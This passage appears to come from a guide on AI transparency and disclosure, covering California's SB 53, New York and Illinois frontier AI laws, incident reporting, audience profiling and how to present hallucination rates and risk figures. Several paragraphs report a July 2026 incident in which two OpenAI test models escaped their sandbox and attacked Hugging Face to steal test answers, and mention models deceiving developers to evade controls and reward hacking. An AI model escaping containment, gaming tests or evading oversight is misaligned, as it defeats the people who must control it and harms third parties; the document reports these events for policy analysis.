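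Illinois followed in July 2026 with a law requiring large AI companies to undergo yearly independent audits, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). SB 53 requires a developer to describe how it uses outside assessors, but does not require yearly audits.

Bills in Congress to regulate frontier AI were still proposals in early December 2026. In October, Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* described companies starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. If a federal rule on incident reporting is adopted and is at least as strict as California's, SB 53 allows the state to accept compliance with that rule in place of compliance with its own.

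### What only officials see

The public has no right to see some of the most informative documents. Large developers in California must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They must also report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts anyone in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours instead of 15 days, according to the act's text from the New York State Senate.

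Both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. California's legislators reasoned that publishing them could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. From 2027 in California and 2028 in New York, officials will produce yearly summaries of incidents, with the information anonymised and combined. A deployer could learn from the summaries that serious incidents had happened, but probably not whether its own supplier's model was involved.

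In July 2026 a serious incident exposed a gap in these rules. Two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Mission Local reported that about 700 AI agents joined the attack, essentially to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider the incident serious enough to trigger SB 53's reporting duty. The public learned the details from OpenAI and a group of outside investigators.

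The Institute for Law & AI thought it "far from clear" whether the breach triggered the reporting laws in California, New York or Illinois. Most of California's definition of a reportable incident depends on death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour. Lawyers could argue over whether a test of hacking skill is also a test designed to elicit deception. The EU's Code of Practice avoids part of this problem because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches whether or not anyone is hurt, and gives developers five days to report them.

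OpenAI asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. In November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement the law, still listed better reporting of serious incidents among the things California needed to achieve. Meanwhile, the state's attorney general opened an investigation into the attack and, in late September, announced a formal demand for information from OpenAI (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). Officials can therefore obtain evidence that the disclosure rules did not give them, but only once they know that something has gone wrong.

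### Redactions and false statements

California and New York let developers redact published documents when necessary to protect trade secrets, their own cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information. It must also keep the full version for five years, but does not have to send it to anyone. Readers can see that something is missing but can't check whether the redaction was necessary. Trade secrets are a broad category, so a developer could argue that a detailed account of a failed safety test would help its competitors.

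Both states also prohibit "materially false or misleading" statements about catastrophic risk and how the developer manages it, and they bar large developers from misleading people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. A company that honestly believed its model was safe but had never tested it could therefore still break the law. Neither act defines "materially", which leaves open whether a court should judge a statement from the perspective of an ordinary user, an investor or a safety researcher.

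This rule doesn't cover a false claim about how often a chatbot gives bad medical advice, because such errors fall outside the definition of catastrophic risk. General consumer protection law may apply instead.

Only California's attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53. The maximum is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it. New York will fine developers up to $3 million for repeat violations. Both states can also penalise a large developer for breaking its own framework, which encourages developers to keep their promises but also to word them vaguely. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how detailed these frameworks should be.

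### How the duties compare

| Reader | Required content | Required clarity | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployers of high-risk systems (EU, from December 2027 or August 2028) | Purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, human oversight | Concise, complete, correct, clear and comprehensible to deployers | Usually the provider first, then national authorities |
| People who encounter AI (EU) | That they are dealing with AI or AI-generated content | Clear and distinguishable, by the first interaction or exposure | National authorities |
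| Companies building on general-purpose models (EU) | What the model can and can't do | Enough for a good understanding | AI Office |
| AI Office (EU) | Technical documentation; for the most capable models, serious incidents too | Set by official templates and the Code of Practice | AI Office |
| The public (California; New York from 2027) | Basic facts about the model; from large developers, a safety framework and summaries of catastrophic risk assessments | Clear and conspicuous publication; New York also requires detail in the framework | State attorney general |
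| State officials (California; New York from 2027) | Critical safety incidents; from large developers, risks of internal use | A "short and plain statement" of each incident | The office that receives the reports, and the attorney general |

The EU's rules on disclosure to deployers, to companies building on a model and to people who encounter AI all describe what the reader should understand as a result. An authority could in principle ask a sample of deployers what an accuracy figure means and find the instructions inadequate if many didn't know. The American laws only require publication. A developer must post documents "clearly and conspicuously" on its website, but a 300-page system card full of jargon could meet that standard if the link were easy to find. SB 53 requires a "short and plain statement" only in incident reports, which the public can't read.

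### Does mandated disclosure work?

Some legal scholars doubt that better drafting would help. Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), argued that mandated disclosure fails so regularly, in fields from mortgages to medicine, that lawmakers should largely stop relying on it. Disclosure works only if lawmakers choose the right information, companies present it well, and people read, understand and use it. Most people do not read it, often for the sensible reason that studying the terms of every purchase would take more time than it is worth.

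Their second objection is that mandates multiply. Disclosure costs the state little and provokes less opposition than a ban, so lawmakers require it whenever a new problem appears. Each new notice may be reasonable by itself, but the same reader has to divide their attention among all of them.

Both objections apply to notices for users. Few people will study a system card before asking a chatbot for a recipe. The labels Article 50 requires are short enough to read, but people who see one on every website may stop noticing them, as many have with cookie banners. These users may then also overlook a more serious warning in the same place.

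The state laws are a weaker example of mandates multiplying. Three states passed frontier AI laws within a year, but New York copied so much of California's wording that one framework and one transparency report may largely satisfy both. The extra work falls mainly on developers and officials, and the public has little more to read than before.

The usual reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider is that a disclosure can work even if most people never read it. Journalists, researchers and large purchasers read it on other people's behalf, and a company that expects them to find a problem has a reason to fix it first. SB 53 has already produced an example. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI disputed the allegation. Whoever is right, the group could make its case because OpenAI had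 published the framework, and people who have never seen the framework could read about the dispute in the news.

Policymakers are also among these readers. Ben-Shahar and Schneider worry that disclosure takes the place of stronger regulation, but lawmakers may not yet know which stronger rules would work. Ziosi and colleagues warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. They see SB 53 as a way to collect the evidence that later rules will need. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also defends mandated transparency as a starting point, arguing that AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

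A watchdog that reads disclosures on behalf of others can compare a framework with a system card, but it can't examine incident reports that go only to officials. A summary of a risk assessment may also leave out the evidence needed to judge whether the conclusion is sound. If the watchdog finds a violation, it can't sue under SB 53 and has to persuade the attorney general to act.

Intermediaries also choose what to read. Frontier models attract reporters and specialist reviewers, and the important decisions about catastrophic risks are collective, so the reply is fairly convincing for those risks. It is much less convincing for an obscure program that ranks job applications at a few hundred firms. The employer may be the only outsider who receives the instructions, and its interests differ from the applicants'. A large employer could insist on seeing error rates for different groups before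 it buys, which would benefit applicants without their having to read anything, but a small one may lack both the expertise to ask and the bargaining power to get an answer.

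## How readers' backgrounds change what they need

Two employers that buy the same program for ranking job applications may need different information about it. An employer that lets the program reject applicants has to know how often it rejects good ones. An employer that uses it only to decide which applications to read first needs less information, because a person will still read them all.

People who face the same decision also differ in what they know and how much they will read. A manager who knows about AI may expect the program to do worse on applications unlike the ones it learned from, while one who knows about recruitment may notice that it ranks nurses low for taking a career break. Some managers are comfortable with percentages and others are not, and some will read forty pages while others stop after one. A reader who has one of these advantages may lack another. An experienced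 recruiter may know nothing about AI, and a statistician who could easily follow the error rates may have only five minutes to look at them.

Communicators often overlook these differences. *What are we talking about when we are talking about the audience?* (McCarthy and Grant, 2024) reviewed 1,360 articles from science communication journals that used the word "audience". Only 4% defined it, and 48% treated the audience as general, mass or "public". Many used the word only once and hardly needed to define it, so the 4% figure overstates the neglect. But even articles that described an audience more closely seldom mentioned its values. About 32% referred to demographics such as age or occupation, 28% to what people knew, and 6% to what they cared about. Age and occupation alone can't show which facts are material to a reader, because that also depends on what the reader stands to lose.

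### Why "lay" and "expert" are not two fixed groups

*Beyond Expertise and Roles* (Suresh, Gomez and colleagues, 2021) examines how researchers who try to explain how AI models work describe their audiences. Some researchers place people on a scale from novice to expert, while others sort them by role, such as "builder" or "consumer". Both methods group together people with different needs. A doctor and a patient may both be "consumers" of a diagnostic tool, but only the doctor can compare its output with years of medical training.

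Suresh and colleagues instead ask what kind of knowledge a person has and what it is about. People gain formal knowledge by studying, instrumental knowledge by using tools, and personal knowledge from their own life experience. Each kind can concern machine learning (how AI models learn from data), the subject the system deals with, or the wider setting where people use it. The table applies this scheme to a program that screens loan applications.

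| Knowledge of | Formal | Instrumental | Personal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | The mathematics of how models learn | Practice with ready-made models | Tricks for making a model perform better |
| Lending | Theories of credit risk | Practice with a bank's scoring software | Memories of a refused loan |
| The wider setting | The history of redlining, the refusal of loans to whole neighbourhoods | Everyday use of voice assistants | The values and experience of a community |

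A refused applicant would be a novice on most scales of expertise, but might be the first to notice that the program treats seasonal workers as unemployed. Knowledge can also carry over from one field to another. Suresh and colleagues cite interviews in which medical staff asked for a basic introduction to AI but already understood, from other clinical technology, that its output would not be perfect. A general warning that the tool makes mistakes would have added nothing for these staff, who consistently wanted to know its specific limitations.

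Calling someone a lay reader or a specialist still makes sense if the field is clear, but it doesn't show what the person wants to do with the information. An auditor may want to examine individual outputs as closely as a developer does, while knowing much less about machine learning. Suresh and colleagues therefore list people's aims separately from their knowledge. These aims include improving a model, deciding how to act on its output, justifying that action to someone else, and contesting a decision.

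The researchers tested their scheme on 58 papers about explaining AI. Of these, 21 discussed improving a model and 21 discussed justifying decisions based on its output, with some papers discussing both. Only seven discussed contesting a decision, and six discussed finding out how a system uses one's data. Papers on these last two aims mostly gave legal reasons for meeting them and seldom proposed how to do so. Researchers had therefore barely begun to design explanations that would help, for example, a job applicant challenge a ranking.

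Suresh and colleagues applied their own categories to papers they had chosen. This shows that the categories are broad enough to describe existing research, but not that developers who use them write better disclosures.

Readers with different backgrounds can also understand the same term differently. Nerlich (2025), in *Public engagement with AI*, gives the example of "AI alignment". Lay readers may think it means making AI generally good or safe, while researchers are often thinking of narrower technical problems such as reward hacking, in which a model scores well without doing what its developers wanted. If a system card reports better alignment because the model cheats less on coding tests, a lay reader could wrongly conclude that its medical advice is safer too.

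### How AI training changes the way people read explanations

Training in AI doesn't always make people more careful readers. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024), in *The Who in XAI* (XAI is short for explainable AI), compared 96 American students taking a university AI course with 53 online workers who said they knew nothing about AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots crossing a field of boulders and a river of lava to fetch food for stranded space explorers. The robots made exactly the same moves, and succeeded or failed in the same way, but each explained itself differently:

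- One gave reasons in everyday language, such as having to wait for a gap between the boulders.
- One only announced its moves, for example "I will stand still".
- One displayed a list of numbers without labels. These were the robot's estimates of how good each possible move was, so they could show which move it rated highest but not why.

Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and how understandable their explanations were, and explained their rankings in writing. Overall, both groups ranked the robot that gave reasons first. They differed more over the other two robots. The AI students' odds of ranking the numerical robot higher were about twice those of the online workers.

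The students found the numbers harder to understand than the announcements, yet they judged the robot that gave numbers more intelligent than the one that announced its moves. Many thought the numbers would help them find faults, even when they did not know what the numbers meant. One student expected to use them to debug the robot, "if I were to understand" them.

The online workers preferred the announcements to the numbers on every quality except intelligence, where they had no clear preference. Some took the numbers as a sign of intelligence because they could not understand them. They also found the announcements reassuring, since a robot that said it would move right and then did so seemed to be working properly. But the announcements contained no evidence that the robot had chosen a good move.

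A page of test scores in a system card could mislead both specialists and lay readers. A specialist might think the scores explain why a model fails, when they only show how often it fails. A lay reader might take a large number of scores as proof of rigorous testing. Developers could reduce both errors by stating next to each score what it can't show.

These results come from a single experiment with imaginary robots, in which nobody had to act on an explanation. The students were still learning about AI, so experienced researchers might have been more cautious. Students and online workers also differ in ways besides AI training. The robot that gave reasons also made jokes, which may have led some participants to prefer it.

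Ehsan and colleagues describe earlier workplace fieldwork that offers some support for this. Business analysts judged a model good or bad by its accuracy score, while data scientists looking at the same score considered what kinds of error the model made. For a model that screens for disease, an analyst might be content with 95% accuracy, while a data scientist would ask whether the other 5% were false alarms or missed cases.

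Evidence about other personal characteristics is thinner. *User Characteristics in Explainable AI* (2024) cites research in which gender and education affected which explanations people preferred and how much they trusted them, but says understanding of these links is limited. A developer therefore can't safely infer from a reader's age, gender or education how that reader will respond to a disclosure, and has to ask readers directly.

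### Mapping what readers believe

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a hazard arises and what affects it. Risk researchers have a method for comparing the public's mental models with what specialists know. Morgan and Fischhoff (2023), in *Mental Models for Scientists Communicating With the Public*, explain that it combines risk analysis, which estimates how likely and how severe a harm is, with psychological studies of how people think things work. The full method has five steps:

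1. Map what specialists know about the hazard.
2. Interview readers with open questions.
3. Survey a larger sample to find out how common each belief is.
4. Write a disclosure that fills the important gaps.
5. Test it on readers and revise it.

Downs, Bruine de Bruin and Fischhoff (2008), in *Parents’ vaccination comprehension and decisions*, carried out the first two steps for childhood vaccines. They worked with experts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) to draw an influence diagram, a chart in which arrows connect the things that affect an outcome. An arrow from vaccination to immunity means that knowing whether a child has had the vaccine helps predict whether the child is immune. The researchers included links that science does not support, so that the diagram would cover whatever parents might say.

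They then used the map to examine four existing messages about the combined vaccine for measles, mumps and rubella (MMR), two from the CDC and two from opponents of vaccination. The CDC leaflet that American doctors had to give parents contained basic facts but did not explain how a vaccine creates immunity. A separate CDC document cited many studies against the claim that the vaccine causes autism, but did not explain why anyone had worried about this or why experts rejected the small study behind the claim.

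Vaccine opponents' messages covered everything in the CDC's messages and more, and connected the points into a story. One of them used statistics that were sometimes wrong or out of context, but a parent could follow its whole argument. Parents who already trusted the CDC and knew how vaccines work could fit the CDC's facts into what they knew, but other parents had little to connect those facts with. A developer that responds to a public worry about its model with a list of passed tests may leave some readers in the same position, because the list doesn't explain what caused the worry or how the tests bear on it.

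Downs and colleagues interviewed 30 parents of toddlers (26 of them mothers) in three American cities by telephone. They began with broad questions, such as how vaccines are supposed to work, and only later asked about particular topics from the map. The order matters because a questionnaire with fixed answers can only detect beliefs that its writers have already thought of.

The number of interviews follows from a rule of thumb that 15 are enough to bring up, at least once, any belief held by 10% or more of the population. If people are chosen at random and mention every belief they hold, the chance of meeting a belief of prevalence p at least once in n interviews is:

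1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 10% of readers hold a belief, the chance that at least one interviewee holds it is about 79% with 15 interviews and 96% with 30. If only 5% hold it, the chance is about 79% with 30 interviews. Fifteen interviews are a reasonable start, but they will miss about one in five of the beliefs that a tenth of readers hold.

Two people independently matched each sentence of the transcripts to the map. Their final choices agreed exactly 67.5% of the time, compared with the 5.8% expected by chance. The interviews showed that many parents lacked basic knowledge of how vaccines work, and that the public debate could confuse even parents who favoured vaccination. The 24 parents who had read the CDC leaflet rated its helpfulness at 6.1 out of 7. But parents gave it only 3.6 for how well it explained the vaccine, against 5.9 for the explanation they received when they first heard of the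 vaccine, usually from a doctor. Asking only whether the leaflet was helpful would not have revealed this weakness in its explanation.

All but one of the children had received every prescribed MMR vaccination, so the study reveals little about parents who refuse. Thirty interviews also cannot show how common a belief is among parents in general, so the method follows them with a survey.

A developer could use all five steps for a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. Its engineers would map how a wrong dose could reach a patient, from causes such as a vague question to safeguards such as a pharmacist's check. Interviews might show that some users think the chatbot looks up every answer in an official database, and a survey would measure whether 2% or 40% of users think so. If 40% do, the disclosure should explain that the chatbot composes its answers and can invent a dose. A warning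 that it "can make mistakes" would not correct the belief, since official databases contain mistakes too. The developer would then ask new readers what they would do with an answer about a dose, and revise the text if they still assumed the answer came from a database.

This takes time, and a developer may replace its model before the work is finished. But people's ideas about how chatbots work probably change more slowly than the chatbots do, so one set of interviews could inform the disclosures for several models.

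### What users, builders and policymakers want to know

*Whose Transparency is it Anyway?* (Smith, Chopra and colleagues, 2026), the largest direct comparison of AI audiences so far, suggests that these audiences want similar things but some find them more often than others. The survey covered 250 end-users of generative AI (systems that produce text, images and other content), 94 builders who developed AI or worked on products that use it, and 56 policymakers who worked in or advised on AI regulation.

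Participants rated the importance of 13 transparency features. People may encounter six of these while using a system: labels on AI output, plain-language explanations, indications of confidence, limits on use, sources, and the hidden instructions that guide a chatbot's answers. The other seven concern how a company governs the system: information about training data, public documentation, reports on social and environmental impact, independent audits, benchmark results, privacy information, and ways to complain or seek redress. Participants also said whether an AI tool they used recently or regularly offered each feature.

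Smith and colleagues then calculated the gap between what people wanted and what they thought they had:

gap = importance − availability

Importance is the average rating from 1 to 5, converted to a scale from 0 to 100. Availability is the percentage of "yes" answers among all "yes" and "no" answers. Across all 13 features, end-users' ratings averaged 81.9 for importance and 46.9 for availability, a gap of 35 points.

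| | End-users | Builders | Policymakers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average importance (0 to 100) | 81.9 | 83.7 | 83.2 |
| Average availability | 46.9% | 65.1% | 60.2% |
| Gap between these averages | 35 | 19 | 23 |
| Say current practice reflects their needs very well | 28% | 53% | 49% |
| Know of or have used model cards | 32% | 76% | 70% |
| Know of or have used system cards | 29% | 73% | 68% |

The three groups rated importance almost equally, so nearly all the difference between their gaps comes from what they thought was available. Some people may not have found information that existed. For example, 80% of builders but only 66% of end-users said their tool provided privacy information. Most companies publish a privacy policy, and builders may know where to look. But the groups may also have had different tools in mind, and the survey did not check what those tools offered.

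The gap has no natural unit because it subtracts a percentage of people from an average rating, so it is more useful for comparing groups than for judging how serious a shortage is. It also leaves out everyone who did not know whether a feature was available, which for independent audits was 121 of the 400 participants. Someone who doesn't know whether an audit exists has not learned anything from it, so the figures may understate how poorly information about audits reaches people.

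All three groups wanted more indications of how confident a system is in its answers. The gap was 55 points for end-users and about 30 for each of the other two groups. End-users cared more than the others about whether an answer was true, and rated sources more highly. Policymakers rated information about training data, social impact and audits more highly.

About a third of policymakers prioritized knowing whether content comes from AI, but only 13 to 15% of end-users and builders did. Smith and colleagues argue that laws such as Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which focus on this kind of notice, meet only a narrow part of the need for transparency. However, the end-users in their survey already knew they were using AI, and the survey did not specifically recruit people who encounter AI without knowing it.

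### How the task changes what people want

The same person may want different information for different tasks. Smith and colleagues first asked all three groups to imagine checking a chatbot's answer about the location of the magnetic north pole, and to choose the most useful kinds of extra information. Builders and policymakers were acting as ordinary users in this task, and all three groups most often chose sources, an explanation and a statement of confidence.

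Each group then received its own scenario. End-users asked a chatbot about a headache that had lasted more than four hours, and the share who chose limits on use rose from 12% to 44%. Builders selected a model for a product, and the share who picked at least one governance feature, such as an audit or a benchmark report, rose from 56% to 77%. Policymakers asked a chatbot about transparency standards for a briefing and were no more likely than before to choose governance features. Smith and colleagues suggest this was because policymakers were still judging an answer rather than making a regulatory decision.

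End-users may have chosen the notice on limits more often in the headache scenario than in the question about the pole because its advice was better, not only because the stakes were higher. In the question about the pole, the notice recommended the system for "educational study support", which is of little help to someone looking up a fact. In the headache scenario, it advised people not to use the system for diagnosis and to consult a professional.

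The sample also limits how far these findings apply. Smith and colleagues recruited 290 participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and 110 through their own professional networks, which supplied most of the policymakers. About two-thirds of participants were under 35, and about two-thirds lived in the United States or South Africa. Only 12 came from the poorest group of countries in the study. All participants spoke English, and the end-users had to use generative AI in their main role. People who avoid AI, or who are affected by other people's AI systems, may have quite different needs.

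### Matching information to decisions

The survey covered policymakers but not investors or campaigning organisations, which often read disclosures about a whole company. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience* (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) proposes starting with the decision each audience has to make. It draws on decades of work on corporate reporting about issues such as climate change and human rights.

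| Audience | Decision | Information it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Investors | Where to put their money | Risks and opportunities for the company's finances |
| Governments | What policies to make and how to enforce them | Effects on society and the economy |
| Civil society organisations | What to campaign for | Effects on people, including their rights |
| AI researchers | How to make systems safer and more secure | Technical evidence about models and systems |

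Different readers can need different accounts of the same event. After OpenAI's models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, an investor would have wanted to know what the attack might cost the company in lawsuits and lost customers. A regulator needed to know whether the reporting rules covered the attack, and a civil society group might have asked whose data the models had accessed. Researchers needed to know how the models escaped and why the monitoring did not stop them. A full technical report might answer the researchers' questions but leave an investor unable to estimate the cost.

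Wallace works for Partnership on AI, which has drafted recommendations on what companies should disclose, and Allison-Hope consults for the organization, so both have a stake in the subject. In their article they argue from experience, and they did not test whether these audiences make better decisions with the recommended information.

Their categories are also too broad to use without further questions. They think benchmark results are unlikely to mean much to policymakers. That may be true of a legislator deciding how to vote, but the EU's AI Office, whose staff make different decisions and have different knowledge of AI, needs test results to supervise the most capable models. Similarly, a pension fund that holds shares in hundreds of companies may want one comparable figure, while a fund considering a large stake in a single developer may hire a specialist to read the system card.

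### How to profile an audience

A developer or deployer can use the following procedure before writing. For a minor update to a familiar product, a few conversations may be enough.

1. **Write down the decision in one sentence.** "A ward manager must decide whether nurses may ask the chatbot about doses" is more useful than "healthcare professionals". If the disclosure has to serve several decisions, profile each one separately, and include people affected by the system who don't use it.
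2. **List the facts that could change that decision.** For the ward manager, these might include how often the chatbot gives a wrong dose, whether its errors are easy to spot, and how often nurses make the same errors without it.
3. **Find out what readers know about AI and about the subject, and keep the two apart.** Ward managers may need no explanation of a dangerous dose but a careful one of why a chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions.
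4. **Check how readers handle numbers and how much they will read.** Ask a few of them to explain an error rate in their own words and say what they would do about it. Give them an existing document and note where they stop.
5. **Interview 15 to 30 people with open questions.** Let them describe how they think the system works and what could go wrong before mentioning any particular risk. If the content depends on how common a mistaken belief is, follow the interviews with a survey.
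6. **Compare the answers with the list of facts.** Begin the disclosure with facts that matter to the decision and that readers don't know or have wrong. Write separate versions only where readers need different facts or explanations, whatever their job titles.
7. **Try the draft on new readers, and repeat the profile when the use changes.** If nurses begin asking the chatbot about drug interactions as well as doses, the ward manager has a new decision to make and may need different facts.

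## Stating risks, test results and uncertainty in numbers and words

A ward manager who asks how often a chatbot gives false answers may find several percentages that are all correct but leave very different impressions. Often they differ because they have different denominators.

### Name the denominator

In November 2026 the testing company Artificial Analysis gave OpenAI's model GPT-6.2 Astra a "hallucination rate" of 59%. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) uses the term for how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer to a factual question. Many readers would take the figure to mean that 59 of every 100 answers are false.

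The figure comes from a test called AA-Omniscience. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, introduced it with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the formula for the current version:

hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partial answers + questions not attempted)

Correct answers do not appear in the denominator, so a reader also needs the model's accuracy, the share of all questions it got right:

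wrong answers as a share of all questions = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

GPT-6.2 Astra guessed wrongly on 59% of the questions it didn't get right. If it got 60 of 100 questions right, it would have guessed wrongly on about 24 of the other 40. Its actual accuracy was at most about 77%, because Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the three highest scores, which ranged from 77% to 79%. At 77% accuracy, about 14 answers in 100 would be wrong.

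Someone who has just received an answer needs another figure, the share of the model's answers that are wrong. The table's last column leaves out questions the model declined or answered only partly.

| If accuracy is | Wrong, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 full answers |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24 | 29 |
| 70% | 18 | 20 |
| 77% | 14 | 15 |

According to its published scores, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting got 79% of questions right and had a net score (the percentage right minus the percentage wrong) of 67. It therefore got about 12% wrong and declined or partly answered the other 9%. Its hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among the questions it didn't get right, was about 57%, although only about one in eight of its full answers was wrong.

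A low rate can be misleading too. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the three lowest rates on the list, at 8%. If such a model answered only 10 of 100 questions correctly, it would get about 7 wrong and decline or partly answer the other 83. It would rarely help users, even though it seldom misled them.

Even specialist writers can confuse these denominators. The news article *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index* described the hallucination rate as a share of all answers, but it reported a model with 54% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, which would add up to 142%. The rate is a share of the questions the model did not answer correctly, so the model gave wrong answers to about 40 questions in 100.

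Companies also use the same name for different measures. By the end of launch day, OpenAI's launch page for an earlier model, GPT-6 Astra, listed its hallucination rate as 2%, according to Fortune (2026), while Artificial Analysis measured 51%. A disclosure should therefore define the rate next to the number.

Here is the GPT-6.2 Astra result for lay readers, with the assumed accuracy of 60%, which a real disclosure would replace with the measured one:

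> We asked the model difficult factual questions. Out of every 100, it got about 60 right and 24 wrong. On the other 16 it gave a partial answer or none. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one, so it's worth checking any fact you plan to rely on.

Specialists need the definition and the test conditions:

> On AA-Omniscience v1.1, at maximum reasoning effort, the model answered 60% of questions correctly and 24% incorrectly, and gave a partial answer or no answer to 16%. Its hallucination rate, the share of all non-correct responses that were incorrect, was 59%. Version 1.1 omits questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with version 1 scores and do not estimate error rates in ordinary use.

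### Choose the measure that fits the use

A disclosure can state its denominator and still report an unhelpful measure. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in groups of four close variants. The researchers put each question to each model six times and used the results to estimate how the model would do with four tries at every variant in a group, or 16 in all.

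| Measure | GPT-6.2 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Right on at least one of 16 tries | 100% | 99.3% |
| Right on a single try | 97.8% | 91.2% |
| Right on all 16 tries | 92.4% | 63.0% |

The two models score equally well on the first measure but very differently on the last. The five top-ranked models scored 96% to 98% on a single try but averaged 86% when all 16 tries had to be right.

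Readers can't work out the last figure from the single-try score. A model with an independent 97% chance of success on each try would get all 16 right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The top models did better than that because they got some questions wrong repeatedly and almost never failed on the others.

The single-try score suits someone who asks a chatbot one question. A hospital that wants software to check thousands of similar prescriptions should ask for the consistency score, because staff need to know whether the software can work unsupervised.

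Scores also depend on the kind of task. On text-only questions, the nine top-ranked models got all 16 tries right in 83% to 97% of groups. On questions with images, they did so in 64% to 89%. A firm that processes only typed documents should look at the text score, and one that reads photographs of damaged cars at the image score.

A writer also has to explain what counts as a failure. Kelly and colleagues count refusals as failures, because a model has no good reason to refuse a harmless question. Without that rule, Claude Opus 5.5 would have scored 67% for consistency instead of 63%. The researchers also kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so a score of 98% does not mean that a model fails on 2% of all easy questions.

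### Give absolute risks before relative ones

An absolute risk is how often something happens, such as 2 errors in 100 answers. A relative risk compares two such rates, as in "half as many errors". The FDA guide advises writers to give absolute risks, not just relative ones, because the same relative change can be trivial or enormous in absolute terms.

In 1995 British authorities warned that newer contraceptive pills doubled the risk of dangerous blood clots. The risk had risen from about 1 in 7,000 women to 2 in 7,000. Many women stopped taking the pill, and *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer et al., 2007) links the scare to an estimated 13,000 additional abortions in England and Wales the following year. The warning was correct, but only the absolute increase, one extra case per 7,000 women, would have helped a woman judge whether to stop.

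AI companies and testers also like relative claims. Artificial Analysis (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra "hallucinates half as much" as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, because the hallucination rate had fallen from 92% to 51%. If both models got 60 of 100 questions right, the number of wrong answers among the other 40 would have fallen from about 37 to about 20. This is a large improvement, but a reader who sees only "half" might imagine a fall from 4 to 2.

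OpenAI's figures show how a relative claim can improve while the absolute benefit shrinks. Fortune reported from archived copies of the page that, on launch day, OpenAI changed the hallucination rate it listed for GPT-6 Astra from 4.2% to 2%, and the rate for GPT-5.6 Sol from 12.2% to 9.4%. The company described its changes that day as fixes that would let users make meaningful comparisons. The original figures would have supported a claim that Astra had 66% fewer hallucinations than Sol, and the revised figures a claim of 79% fewer, even though the gap between the models had narrowed from 8 percentage points to 7.4.

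A deployer that knows its own error rate can still use a relative change to estimate how an upgrade would affect that rate. The relative change should appear next to the two absolute rates.

### Use counts of people or answers for readers who struggle with percentages

Some people react differently to a frequency such as "10 out of 100" than to 10%, although the two are mathematically the same. Peters and colleagues (2006), in *Numeracy and Decision Making*, asked people to judge how dangerous a psychiatric patient was. Participants who were less good with numbers saw less danger when told that 10% of similar patients commit a violent act than when told that 10 out of every 100 do. The format made little difference to participants who were good with numbers. A frequency may help people picture the patients who become violent better than an abstract percentage does.

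This evidence concerns how risky something feels, and the evidence on understanding is less favourable to frequencies. In *Communicating Data About the Benefits and Harms of Treatment*, Woloshin and Schwartz (2011) gave nearly 3,000 American adults tables about drugs in several formats. Those who saw percentages understood the tables slightly better than those who saw frequencies. For a mixed audience, the safest choice is to give both, as in "2% of answers, or 2 in every 100".

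Writers should use the same denominator throughout, whichever format they choose. In an experiment by Yamagishi (1997), students rated a cancer that kills 1,286 people out of 10,000 as riskier than one that kills about 24 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. If a model makes 1 error in 50 on one task and 3 in 1,000 on another, the first rate should appear in the model card as 20 in 1,000.

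### Tie words such as "low" to a range

People disagree widely about what words like "likely" mean, according to earlier research cited in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020). Knapp, Raynor and Berry (2004) told some heart patients that constipation was a "common" side effect of a statin, and told others that it affected 2.5% of patients. "Common" is the official European term for a risk between 1% and 10%. Both groups overestimated their own chance of getting constipation, putting it at 34% on average when given the word and 8% when given the number.

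A key at the front of the document does not stop readers from misinterpreting probability words, because few people consult it. Budescu and colleagues (2014) tested statements from the United Nations climate panel on readers in 24 countries. Readers interpreted the panel's probability words as closer to 50% than the panel intended, but came nearer to the intended meaning when the sentence itself included the numerical range.

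The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which advises the EU on risks in food, has a fixed scale for how probable its scientists think a conclusion is:

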